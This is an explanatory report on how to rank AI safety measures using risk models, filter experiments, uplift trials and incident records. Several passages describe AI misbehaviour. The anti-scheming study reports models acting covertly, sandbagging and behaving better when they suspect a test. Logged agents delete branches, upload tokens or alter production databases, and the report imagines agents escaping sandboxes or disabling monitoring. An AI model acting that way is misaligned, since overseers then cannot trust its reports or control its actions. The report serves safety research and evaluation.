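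The wording also has to separate a measure's effect from the reasons for adopting it. Developers may add monitoring because they have just had an accident, so an expert who hears that a developer has added monitoring could reasonably expect more accidents, even if monitoring prevents them. Researchers can avoid this by asking the expert to imagine that a coin toss decided whether the developer adopted the measure.

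Researchers should check experts' answers against events. A common method is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 20 percent gets 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. Forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 20 percent expects an average score of 0.16 by saying so, 0.18 by saying 5 percent and 0.20 by saying 40 percent.

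When forecasters predict what will happen with and without a safety measure, normally only one of the predictions can be checked, because a developer either adopts the measure or doesn't. A company with 20 teams that use AI agents could test both predictions by randomly choosing ten teams to get a new monitoring system. Forecasters would predict how many unauthorised actions each group's agents would take over three months, and staff would afterwards check both groups' logs in the same way. Estimates from forecasters who did well could also be used in a risk model.

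Scoring works much less well for forecasts of catastrophes. If the true chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 and a forecaster says 1 in 10,000, the error adds less than a millionth of a point to the expected Brier score, but it makes a measure against the attack look a tenth as valuable. No realistic number of questions would reveal the error. Researchers have to score people on frequent events, such as successful attacks on filters, and hope that their skill carries over to rare ones. That assumption is fairly safe when a developer compares two filters against the same kind of attack, but much weaker when the developer compares a filter with a measure against a disaster that has never happened.

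## Can a risk model put a number on what a measure adds?

A filter's effect on the chance of a serious attack is hard to judge directly. A risk model splits the judgement into smaller ones, such as how many people will attempt the attack and how often each stage succeeds, and calculates the overall risk from them. Engineers have long used such models for nuclear plants and aircraft. In December 2025 SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, published a version for AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

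### The six steps

1. The modellers choose scenarios. Each combines a kind of attacker, a kind of target and a form of attack. Of the many possible combinations, Murray and colleagues kept nine, ranging from an amateur who sends fraudulent emails to a state that steals missile designs.
2. They split each scenario into parameters: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack. The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' methods into 14 tactics.
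3. They estimate a baseline, which is the value of each parameter if attackers got no useful help from AI. They use crime statistics and past cases, and a specialist reviews the figures.
4. They choose indicators of what an AI model can do. Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks: Cybench, with 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench, with 40 real software flaws.
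5. Experts estimate the uplift from AI. They consider a model that can solve tasks up to a certain difficulty, and estimate each parameter for attackers who have full use of it.
6. A computer combines the estimates by simulation. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for each parameter from the range that this expert finds plausible, and calculates the year's damage. Many repetitions produce a range of possible totals.

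The fifth step takes the most work. In one scenario, a gang attacks small businesses with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The scenario has ten parameters, and Murray and colleagues asked about five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates and then revise them after a discussion. They invited 43 security experts, and nine accepted. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented security experts.

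### What the cyber models found

With the AI models of autumn 2025, expected damage exceeded the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most for amateur phishing, where AI can write personalised emails and gather facts about the victims. If AI could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks, expected damage would be even higher.

Murray and colleagues also divided the credit for each change among the parameters, using logarithms because the parameters are multiplied together. If AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled their chance of success, damage would be eight times the baseline, and the chance of success would get two thirds of the credit (log 4 / log 8). No parameter was consistently the main cause across the nine scenarios, though the number of attempts per attacker never ranked first.

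In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, expected damage fell. The simulated experts had argued that current AI tools could get in the way of skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues think part of the fall came from how these experts expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulation calculates the average as

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

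Suppose the baseline is between 1 and 27 attackers, most likely 2, for an average of 6. An expert then estimates that with AI there would be between 2 and 4 attackers, most likely 3, for an average of 3. The most likely number has risen by half, but the calculated risk has halved because the expert gave a narrower range.

Human and simulated experts both assessed the ransomware attack on small businesses. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. These gaps multiply, so the increase in total damage that the human experts predicted could be more than ten times what the simulated experts predicted. Murray and colleagues call all their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

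The nine risk models also leave out AI developers' safeguards. They assume attackers have full use of the AI, because determined attackers could get around the protections on leading AI models. Murray and colleagues suggest adding safeguards later, as the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access.

### How a measure changes the result

A risk model represents a safety measure as a change to one or more parameters. Identity checks might reduce the number of attackers, account bans might reduce the number of attempts, and filters might lower the chance of success at any stage where attackers want the AI's help. The resulting fall in expected damage is the measure's marginal risk reduction.

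Suppose attackers make 200 ransomware attempts a year. They have to get into a company's network, take control of it, and lock the files before anyone stops them. Their chances are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, each assuming success at the stage before, and a successful attack does $10 million of damage. The expected damage per year is

200 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × $10 million = $20 million

Halving any of the three chances saves $10 million, so a developer should look for the measure that lowers any one of them by the largest proportion for its cost. That measure may not target the least likely stage, locking the files. Suppose $1 million would buy either a filter that lowers the chance of getting in from 0.5 to 0.3 or one that lowers the chance of locking the files from 0.1 to 0.08. The first saves $8 million and the second saves $4 million.

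Locking the files is the stage least likely to succeed, but it still deserves attention because AI could make the most difference there. Better AI could raise the chance of locking the files tenfold, but could at most double the chance of getting in.

Attackers often have a second route. Say that an attack through a software flaw succeeds with a probability of 0.010, as above, and an attack through a fraudulent email with a probability of 0.008. If attackers try both and the results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

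1 − (1 − 0.010) × (1 − 0.008) ≈ 0.0179

Halving the chance of the software route lowers the total to about 0.0130, a cut of 28 percent. Halving the chance of a stage that both routes need, such as locking the files, cuts the total by about 50 percent. (Routes that share a stage are not fully independent, so SaferAI's method calculates the shared stage separately.)

Now suppose attackers can try only one route and always choose the better one. At first they all use the software flaw and do $20 million of damage. If a filter halves their chance of success to 0.005, they switch to email, where their chance is 0.008, and still do $16 million of damage. The filter saves $4 million instead of the $10 million it would save if they didn't switch, and even blocking the software route completely would save no more than $4 million.

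Halving the email route would save another $6 million, but it would have saved nothing without the filter on the software route, because nobody was using email. The developer should therefore assess the two measures together, and compare their combined saving of $10 million with that of a single measure that halves a shared stage, which would save the same amount.

Real attackers would not all switch so easily. If half of them could use only the software route, halving its chance of success would save $7 million. Some might also give up when attacks fail more often, which would increase the savings. SaferAI's cyber models do not link the number of attackers to the chance of success, so they would leave out this effect.

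Safeguards on an AI model cannot prevent the attacks that would succeed without AI, a limit the example has so far ignored. Suppose that without AI the three chances would be 0.25, 0.2 and 0.08. Attackers would then do $8 million of damage a year, so AI adds $12 million of the current $20 million. A safeguard that kept three quarters of attackers from getting any help from AI would save $9 million a year, and a perfect one would save $12 million.

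### Importance measures from nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers have a similar problem when they decide which pumps, valves and alarms matter most. They use several importance measures, and *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) stresses that an analyst has to choose among them before starting. Three of them can be applied to the stages of an attack:

- Risk reduction worth compares the current risk with the risk if a component never failed. For an attack, this means that attackers never get past a certain stage.
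- Risk achievement worth compares the current risk with the risk if a component always failed, so that attackers always get past the stage.
- Birnbaum importance is the change in total risk for a small change in one component's probability. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) defines it as a partial derivative.

Engineers often express risk reduction worth and risk achievement worth as ratios. The table uses dollars, for the attack with a single route.

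| Stage | Chance of success | Saved if attackers never succeed | Yearly damage if they always succeed | Saved per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 0.5 | $20 million | $40 million | $0.4 million |
| Taking control | 0.2 | $20 million | $100 million | $1 million |
| Locking the files | 0.1 | $20 million | $200 million | $2 million |

Risk reduction worth ranks the three stages equally, because blocking any of them stops the attack. Risk reduction worth is more informative when there are two independent routes. Blocking the software route would remove 55 percent of the risk, blocking the email route would remove 44 percent, and blocking a stage shared by both would remove all of it. These figures are upper limits on what a measure could achieve. *RIoTS* (2019), a method for analysing threats to the supply chains of internet-connected devices, notes that nobody can remove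 every risk completely and suggests using the lowest practical level of risk instead of zero.

Locking the files ranks first by risk achievement worth. This metric helps a developer decide which new AI ability would be most dangerous if attackers had it, or which existing safeguard would increase risk most if lost.

Birnbaum importance also ranks locking the files first, with a value five times that of getting in. But a developer can't tell from this ranking which measure to buy, since it may be much easier to take a percentage point off one stage than another. In the earlier comparison, the filter against getting in removed 20 points worth $0.4 million each, which saved $8 million, and the filter against locking removed 2 points worth $2 million each, which saved $4 million. The developer has to recalculate these values after adopting either filter.

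### How certain is the order?

Suppose a developer is choosing between two measures that cost the same. Account bans would cut the $20 million of damage by 20 to 60 percent, and a new filter would cut it by 30 to 40 percent. If every value in each range is equally likely, bans save $8 million on average and the filter saves $7 million. Bans save more than the filter in 62.5 percent of simulations.

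That percentage is more useful than a separate range of savings for each measure. If there could be anywhere from 20 to 2,000 attempts a year, bans might save between $0.4 million and $120 million, and the filter between $0.6 million and $80 million. The number of attempts changes both savings by the same factor, so bans still save more in 62.5 percent of simulations. The developer has to compare the measures within each simulation to see this, because the two ranges overlap too much to show which measure is better.

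It should also report the average difference, because a measure that does slightly better in most simulations can do much worse in the rest. If a measure saves $1 million more than its rival in 90 percent of simulations and $50 million less in the other 10 percent, it saves $4.1 million less on average.

Disagreement between experts can look like chance in the simulation results. The human experts' distribution of total damage for the ransomware scenario was so lopsided that its average lay above the middle half of the results. Because each simulation uses one expert's estimates, a developer can check how the order of measures changes from expert to expert. If five of nine experts' estimates always favour bans and the other four always favour the filter, bans will rank above the filter in about 56 percent of simulations. Running more simulations would not resolve the disagreement, so the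 developer should ask the experts the reasons for it.

More evidence improves a ranking only if it could change the order. Choosing bans saves an average of $8 million. A developer that knew both effects exactly would always choose the better measure and save about $8.58 million on average. A perfect trial is therefore worth at most $580,000 for each year that the choice lasts, and a real trial is worth less.

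*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* suggests studying the parameters whose uncertainty most raises the upper estimate of risk. This makes sense for deciding whether a risk is tolerable, but it can waste effort when choosing which measure to adopt. In the example, the number of attempts is by far the most uncertain parameter, but knowing it exactly would not change whether bans or the filter ranks higher. It could matter if the developer were comparing either measure with one against a different risk, such as theft of its model's weights.

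### Limits of the method

SaferAI's researchers list several weaknesses that could distort a ranking. One is that experts estimate the average damage of an attack and their uncertainty about that average, but not how bad the worst attacks could be. The model therefore probably underestimates total risk where rare disasters cause much of the harm, and measures against them would rank too low. The researchers recommend modelling these extreme cases separately.

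The estimates also depend on accurate tests of AI ability. If testers fail to bring out what a model can do, or the model deliberately performs badly, every scenario will understate the risk. Murray and colleagues left out improvements in victims' defences because they assumed attackers would adopt AI faster.

Researchers have had little chance to check the results against events. Attackers rarely publish their failures, victims often hide successful attacks, and few recorded harms can be traced directly to AI. In one small test, the researchers changed three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a security expert for review, who objected to all three altered figures. This is encouraging, but it shows only that one expert could spot them. The researchers also compared different groups of estimators, but acknowledge that two groups can agree and both be wrong. They hope to predict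 the results of future uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI.

The method works best when an identifiable chain of events leads to a measurable harm. SaferAI's researchers think it could extend from cyberattacks to biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control over AI, but they make no such claim for bias or unemployment. A developer that used only this method would have no estimates for measures against discrimination, and should not assume that those measures add nothing.

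### Are rough numbers better than none?

SaferAI's researchers argue that even uncertain numbers are useful because people can find out that they were wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, the modellers have a reason to review the model. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to disprove. Experts can also use numbers for each stage to see where they disagree.

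Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, are more cautious. They consider whether companies should set limits on acceptable risk and compare their risk estimates with those limits. They think a common unit would help a company divide its safety budget consistently between, say, cyber and biological risks. But they think current estimates are too unreliable to be the basis for deciding whether to release a model. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the most serious risks are rare or may be ones nobody has thought of. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them.

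They also worry that companies would produce low estimates to get the decisions they wanted, and that precise figures would make those estimates look more credible than they are. One remedy they suggest is to have different people assess different stages of an attack, which would make it harder for anyone to manipulate the overall estimate.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that, until risk estimates become more reliable, they should inform decisions but not determine them. For now, they want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds, levels of AI ability that trigger extra safeguards, and to use risk estimates to help decide where to set those thresholds.

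Choosing between two measures against the same attack requires less accuracy than deciding whether a model is safe to release. A company that estimates ten times too many attempts could wrongly hold back a model, but it would still rank bans and a filter against that attack in the right order. Inaccurate estimates are a much bigger problem when a developer compares a filter against fraud with a safeguard against biological weapons, because the errors in the two estimates are unlikely to cancel out.

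Murray and colleagues likewise think their results can help people set priorities, though not as exact figures. The present results may not be reliable enough even for that, since a narrower range can make an increase in risk look like a decrease. The structure of the models is easier to defend than the numbers in them. A developer can learn from the structure that attackers may switch routes, or that two measures act on the same stage, without trusting any particular estimate.

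A developer that puts bans ahead of a filter without using numbers has still assumed that bans will do more good for their cost. It can write that assumption down and calculate a break-even point, as with the weights for different harms. If bans would still come first with half their estimated effect, the developer has a good reason to start with them. In the example, however, the filter would do equally well for its cost if the average effect of bans were only an eighth smaller. The developer should then treat the two as roughly tied and choose on other grounds, such as which would keep working if its other safeguards failed.

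## What do experiments and accident records show about how much measures help?

Experiments can replace some of the guesses in a risk model. Researchers compare outcomes with and without a measure, and keep everything else the same. To test a filter, they can send a model the same requests once with the filter off and once with it on. To test a training method, they can compare copies of a model from before and after the training. When a test involves people learning a task, the same person can't be tested both ways, because they would already know the task the second time. Researchers instead assign people at random to two groups.

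### Filters against weapons requests

In 2025 Anthropic published a comparison of a model with and without filters that block requests for help with weapons. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) generated thousands of requests about chemical weapons, each meant to get past a model's safeguards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 86 percent of them with only its safety training and 4.4 percent with the filters running, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the filters raised the share refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

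The 86 percent depends heavily on how the researchers chose the requests, since they discarded any that failed against a model with no safety training. Sharma and colleagues also tried an earlier version of the filters on a sample of prompts that human testers had written, and the success rates were much lower:

| Safeguards in place | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
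| Safety training and an input filter | 2% |
| Safety training, an input filter and an output filter | 0.5% |

The filters cut successful attempts by about 95 percent in both comparisons, but this was a fall of 82 percentage points with the generated requests and only 13.5 points with the human ones. A measure's effect also depends on which measures are already in place. The output filter lowered the success rate by only 1.5 points because the input filter was already running, and it would probably have lowered it far more if the researchers had added it first.

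The human testers attacked an early version of the filter that no company could sell because it refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic. A later version refused about 1.7 percent and did better on the same prompts, but the testers had not written those prompts to beat it. The 0.5 percent from the early version and the 0.38 points from the chemical-weapons filters come from different systems, so a developer should not combine them.

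Anthropic has since replaced these filters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the newer system. A check that uses very little compute monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a stronger filter, whose output contributes to the final decision.

| | Older filters | Newer filters |
|---|---|---|
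| Extra computing power | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Effect on ordinary traffic | 0.38 points more refusals | 0.05% refused |
| Serious failures per 1,000 attempts by testers | 0.019 | 0.005 |

A serious failure here means one method got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give.

Anthropic reports an 87 percent drop in refusals. However, Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073 percent of ordinary traffic. The drop from that rate is about a third.

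The improvement in serious failures is also uncertain. Testers found 13 in about 695,000 attempts on the older design and 1 in about 198,000 on the newer one. If the newer design were no better, they would have found 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time. The two designs also protected different models.

The drop in the computing power that filters need is much clearer, and it may matter more for a ranking. A filter that removes the same amount of risk with a twentieth of the computing power removes twenty times as much risk per unit of computing power. A developer that still relied on the 2025 figures could rank filters far too low.

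Average refusal rates can hide a burden on a few users. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that in June 2026, asking Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered filters that switched the user to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut such switches for biology questions by about 85 percent in the company's own testing. That is a large gain for biologists, but to rank the update against other safety measures, a developer would also need to know how many more harmful requests got through.

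### Training against covert behaviour

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI taught two OpenAI models to reason about written rules against deception before acting. They tested the models before and after this training in more than 180 simulated situations unlike those used in it. To measure scheming, they counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

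The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers edited this suspicion out of the reasoning, and rarer when they added it. The researchers concluded that some of the improvement might have come from models recognising the tests.

Suppose a model never acts covertly when it recognises a test. Before training, it recognises 20 percent of tests and acts covertly in 16 percent of the others, so researchers measure covert action in about 13 percent of all tests. After training, it recognises 95 percent of tests and acts covertly in 8 percent of the others, so they measure 0.4 percent. The measured rate has fallen by 97 percent, but in real work, where the model does not suspect a test, the rate has only halved, from 16 to 8 percent.

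These numbers are invented, and the true effect could be much closer to 97 percent. A model might also suspect a test during real work and behave well there for the same reason. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a commentary on Anthropic's tests of a later model, raises this possibility. It also describes an attempt to suppress the suspicion by adjusting the model's internal activity. The adjustment made the model mention tests less often but had little effect on suspicions the model did not put into words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

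A developer could avoid the problem by giving the retrained model to half of its teams, chosen at random, and comparing the two groups' real work, but this takes a lot of data if covert actions are rare. If they occurred in 1 of every 10,000 tasks and the training halved that rate, 100,000 tasks in each group would produce about 10 cases without the retraining and 5 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With a million tasks in each group, the counts would be about 100 and 50, and a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

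### How much help do attackers get from AI?

A safeguard against misuse can remove no more risk than AI adds through uplift, the extra success that attackers get from using it. Hong and colleagues (2026) measured uplift in a real laboratory with 153 novices in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned half to use mid-2025 AI models and the internet, and half to use the internet alone. The novices attempted a series of tasks like those needed to produce a virus.

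Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 others (6.6 percent). This difference is too small to suggest that AI made anyone perform worse, but so few people finished that the trial could not have detected a moderate benefit on this measure either. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

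If AI multiplies attackers' successes by u, the largest share of them that a perfect safeguard could prevent is

1 − 1/u

For an uplift of 1.4, the preventable share of successes is 29 percent. At the top of the range it is 62 percent, and for an uplift of 1 or less it is zero. A filter that stopped 95 percent of requests would therefore have cut successes at a typical task by at most about 27 percent. A successful attack also requires much more than success at one task.

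Developers have since reported more uplift from stronger models. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September versions describes one model in two forms, and the form sold for general use has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity.

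Anthropic's statement doesn't conflict with the trial, because the statement is the company's own judgement about skilled groups and the trial tested novices. But a developer should not use the 2025 result to rank biology filters low in late 2026. If a new model raised uplift from 1.4-fold to 10-fold, a perfect filter could prevent at most 90 percent of successes, up from 29 percent.

### From a test result to a reduction in risk

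Suppose 100 people a year try to get a model's help with a weapon. The table starts from Anthropic's 2025 filter result and adds one consideration at a time. The other figures are assumptions.

| Consideration | Assumption | What the filter prevents in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | Successful requests fall from 86% to 4.4% | 81.6 people getting help |
| Other measures | Account monitoring would have stopped half of them anyway | 40.8 people getting help |
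| Adaptation | A quarter of the rest find another way to get help | 30.6 people getting help |
| Uplift | Help raises the chance of carrying out an attack from 1% to 1.4% | 0.12 attacks |
| Severity | 5% of attacks kill or injure at least 100 people | 0.006 attacks of that size |

The filter blocks 95 percent of requests in the test, but prevents about one large attack every 160 years. The filter might still be very valuable, depending on how much harm attacks do. If every large attack harmed 100 people and smaller ones harmed nobody, it would spare about 0.6 people a year. If one attack in 1,000 killed a million people, it would save about 120 lives a year. We can't tell from the filter experiment which case is closer to the truth.

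The number of real attempts multiplies everything else in the table. Anthropic got some unplanned evidence about this number when its biology filters failed to run on contractors' conversations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a Claude model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk in the review that followed. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

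When nothing turns up in n cases, statisticians can usually assume that the true rate is below 3/n. Here that means fewer than about one serious attempt in 44 million conversations, provided that the review missed nothing. But this limit may not apply to the public, which includes people who set out to misuse the model, because the contractors were paid to use it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes many cases of misuse, from cyberattacks to surveillance of dissidents. The company chose them because they were notable, so they can't be used to estimate a rate either.

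Records of earlier plots provide evidence about severity. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites a database with 387 chemical plots in which someone apparently intended to release an agent. Someone released one in 214 of those plots, and 11 of the 214 (about 5 percent) caused 100 or more casualties. Of 89 biological plots, 23 ended with someone using an agent. These counts exclude vague plans and threats made only for extortion. Help from a capable model could raise any of these shares, so they are a starting point for an estimate about AI.

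Attackers also respond to safeguards. Anthropic reports that sophisticated groups continually test its defences, which a fixed set of test requests can't reproduce. Paid testers provide better evidence because they can try something new after each failure, but they may stop too soon, since Sharma and colleagues paid out once an answer had half the detail of an unrestricted one. On the other hand, attackers who get past a filter may get worse help. Cunningham and colleagues found that two methods of evading the older filters cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74 percent to 32 percent with one method and 49 percent with the other.

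The overlap with other measures is easier for a developer to test, but many published figures leave it out. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess the safety of its own conversations. Claude flagged 78 percent of those that a stronger classifier flagged, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. A developer that already ran the stronger classifier on every conversation would gain only from misuse that the classifier missed. Zhang and colleagues write that the method has revealed large-scale misuse that others had not identified, which is a better reason to add it than the 78 percent figure.

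*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes the opposite case. Suppose a monitor catches 90 of 100 harmful requests, but the model would have refused 85 of those 90 by itself. The monitor then prevents only five harmful answers. A developer can find this number by sorting the model's responses by whether they gave harmful help, as the researchers did, and then counting how many of the harmful ones the monitor caught.

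### How aviation scored measures against past accidents

Aviation safety experts can start from real accidents. In the late 1990s, US regulators and the airline industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to reduce deaths on commercial flights. Its analysts took past accidents one at a time, worked out what had gone wrong, and proposed measures that might have prevented each problem. They scored every measure from 0 to 6 on three points:

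- Power is how well the measure would have dealt with the problem if everything had worked as intended.
- Confidence is how likely people and equipment are to perform as intended.
- Applicability is how often the problem is likely to occur on future flights.

They combined the scores with a formula:

effectiveness = power × (confidence / 6) × (applicability / 6)

Suppose a new cockpit alarm scores 5 for power, 4 for confidence and 3 for applicability, and a training course scores 3, 6 and 5. The alarm's effectiveness is about 1.7 and the course's is 2.5. The course ranks higher, although the alarm is more powerful, because crews are more likely to use the training well and to need it. The team also rated each measure's feasibility, so a highly effective proposal could still rank below one that airlines could adopt sooner.

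The formula has some of the weaknesses of expert ratings. A measure that scores 6 for power does not necessarily prevent twice as many accidents as one that scores 3. But the analysts had to judge how each measure would have affected particular accidents, using flight recordings and investigators' reports, which is much harder to do carelessly than agreeing that a measure would be "effective".

The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US airlines, reports that the fatality risk of commercial flights fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. It credits the team's work along with new aircraft, new regulations and other activities. Newer aircraft would have made flying safer even without the team's recommendations. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* similarly attributes safety in aerospace to engineering decisions throughout development, with testing as only one of many steps.

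The ranking deserves credit for only part of the fall that came from the team's measures. Suppose risk started at 100 and would have fallen to 40 without the team, but its measures lowered it to 17. If the airlines had adopted the same measures in a worse order, risk might have fallen to 22 by the same year. The measures would then account for 23 points of the fall, and the ranking for 5 of those. Nobody knows the real figures, because there was no comparable airline industry that adopted the measures in a different order.

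### Could AI incident records support the same method?

A developer can already try the method on its own incidents. Of the three cases from Anthropic's log, requiring a person to approve every deletion would probably have stopped one, in which an agent deleted code branches. Keeping tokens and database passwords out of agents' reach would probably have stopped the other two, in which one agent uploaded a login token and another tried to alter a production database, so this measure scores higher. Three cases are far too few for a ranking, but a company with thousands of agents may soon have hundreds. It can also count how many actions its agents took.

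Public databases are a much weaker basis for ranking measures. Many of their entries come from news reports, and journalists hear about some harms far more often than others. The victim of a fraudulent email may never learn that AI wrote it, whereas an airline cannot hide a crash. Suppose a database holds 50 accidents with self-driving cars and 50 AI-assisted frauds. If journalists hear of half the accidents and one fraud in 1,000, there were actually 100 accidents and 50,000 frauds. A developer that used the database's counts to score measures would give accidents 500 times too much weight relative to frauds.

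Under-reporting also changes over time, which makes it hard to tell whether a measure worked. Analysts need exposure data as well, meaning how often people used the systems that could have caused harm. Aviation has exposure data because airlines count their flights, but AI companies seldom publish comparable figures.

Suppose that reported incidents double from 100 to 200 in a year, while use of AI grows fivefold and the share of incidents reported rises from 5 to 10 percent. The actual number of incidents stays at 2,000, so the rate per use falls by 80 percent. Someone who saw only the reports would conclude that safety measures had failed.

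The method also gives no credit to a measure for preventing a kind of catastrophe that has never happened. Protection against an AI-assisted pandemic, for example, would score zero against every past incident. As with near misses, the absence of such catastrophes so far is weak evidence that the risk is small.

Airlines faced a milder version of this problem once they had prevented most crashes. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team turned to data from routine flights to look for events that often come before an accident, such as an unstable approach to a runway. AI developers could likewise count the times agents get out of a test environment, use a password without permission or try to switch off monitoring. They would also need to count tasks to work out how often these events happen.

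Such records could help a developer rank measures against the early steps of a catastrophe. If agents escaped from test environments 40 times in a million tasks and a new barrier cut this to 10, the developer would have good evidence that the barrier reduces escapes. The developer would still have to estimate how often an escape would lead to serious harm, and would have no such record for a measure that worked only after an escape.

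## What should be asked of a developer that will accept only some measures?

A measure removes no risk if the developer refuses to adopt it. People who want a developer to be safer, such as its own engineers, a regulator or an outside researcher, therefore have to choose what to ask for. The measure that would remove the most risk may not be the best one to request, depending on why the developer makes concessions.

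### When the developer weighs safety against cost

*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, examines a common model of this choice. The model assumes that a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness, such as speed or revenue, and will use this safety budget on the measures that add the most safety for the usefulness lost. An adviser can then help by finding measures that remove more risk for the same loss of usefulness, or by persuading the developer to accept a larger budget.

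The model fits a rushed developer that shares the adviser's aims, such as one that has a competitor a year behind and believes that letting it catch up would be a disaster. The model also fits a developer that cares less about the risks but will concede changes up to a fixed total cost, perhaps because valued employees are threatening to quit. Those employees choose the changes, so they will pick the ones that add the most safety per unit of cost. In both cases, the ranking by risk reduction per unit of cost applies without adjustment.

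Under the model, a rushed developer that gets further ahead needs extra speed less, so it should spend more on safety. Research that makes its AI more capable could therefore increase its safety budget. Redwood Research expects this effect to be weaker than it looks, because advances spread to competitors through products, new hires and hacking.

### When the developer has to satisfy somebody else

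Many developers adopt safety measures because regulators, staff or the public expect them to. These developers look for the cheapest way to satisfy those people, who may have different beliefs about what is dangerous.

Suppose a developer is considering four measures. The last column gives the amount of public reassurance each would provide, on an invented scale.

| Measure | Cost | Points of risk removed | Reassurance |
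|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights from insiders | 2 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Monitoring internal agents | 2 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Publishing an outside audit | 2 | 0.6 | 4 |
| Appointing an ethics board | 1 | 0.1 | 3 |

If the developer accepts 4 units of cost and lets an adviser choose the measures, the adviser picks the first two, which remove 3.6 points of risk. If the developer instead wants 6 units of reassurance at the lowest cost, it picks the audit and the ethics board, which cost 3 units and remove 0.7 points.

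The adviser's two ways of helping now work badly. The developer wouldn't protect the weights even if engineers halved the cost. If public pressure grew until the developer needed 8 units of reassurance, it would add either weight protection or monitoring, with no preference between them. It would then spend 5 units and remove at most 2.7 points of risk, which is less than the adviser could have removed with 4 units.

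A legal limit on total risk would tie the developer's actions to safety again, because the developer would have to find real reductions. One researcher, in a Redwood Research post, doubts that governments will set such a limit. The researcher expects AI companies to run a risk of perhaps 10 or 20 percent a year that AI systems take control from humans, and thinks governments that believed this would do something much more drastic. If a company did meet the limit, the researcher would distrust its risk assessment. The forecast is one person's judgement, but the distrust is reasonable wherever a company assesses itself.

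### Ranking requests by their chance of success

For developers under outside pressure, Redwood Research suggests rating measures by political feasibility, meaning how much effort an adviser would need to get each one adopted. That depends on the measure's cost to the developer, how easy the request is to explain, which groups happen to like it, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

Suppose two requests need equal effort. One measure would remove 3 points of risk and has a 10 percent chance of adoption, so asking for it yields an expected reduction of 0.3 points. The other would remove only 1 point but has a 60 percent chance of adoption, so asking for it yields 0.6 points. The smaller measure is the better request, although it would rank lower by risk reduction alone.

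This comparison leaves out two things. The developer might have adopted the popular measure without being asked, and it might adopt a measure in name only. A fuller formula is:

expected gain = (chance of adoption if asked − chance if not asked) × share of the benefit delivered × points of risk removed

Suppose the developer had a 25 percent chance of adopting the smaller measure anyway, and would deliver only 80 percent of its benefit. The expected gain from asking falls to 0.28 points:

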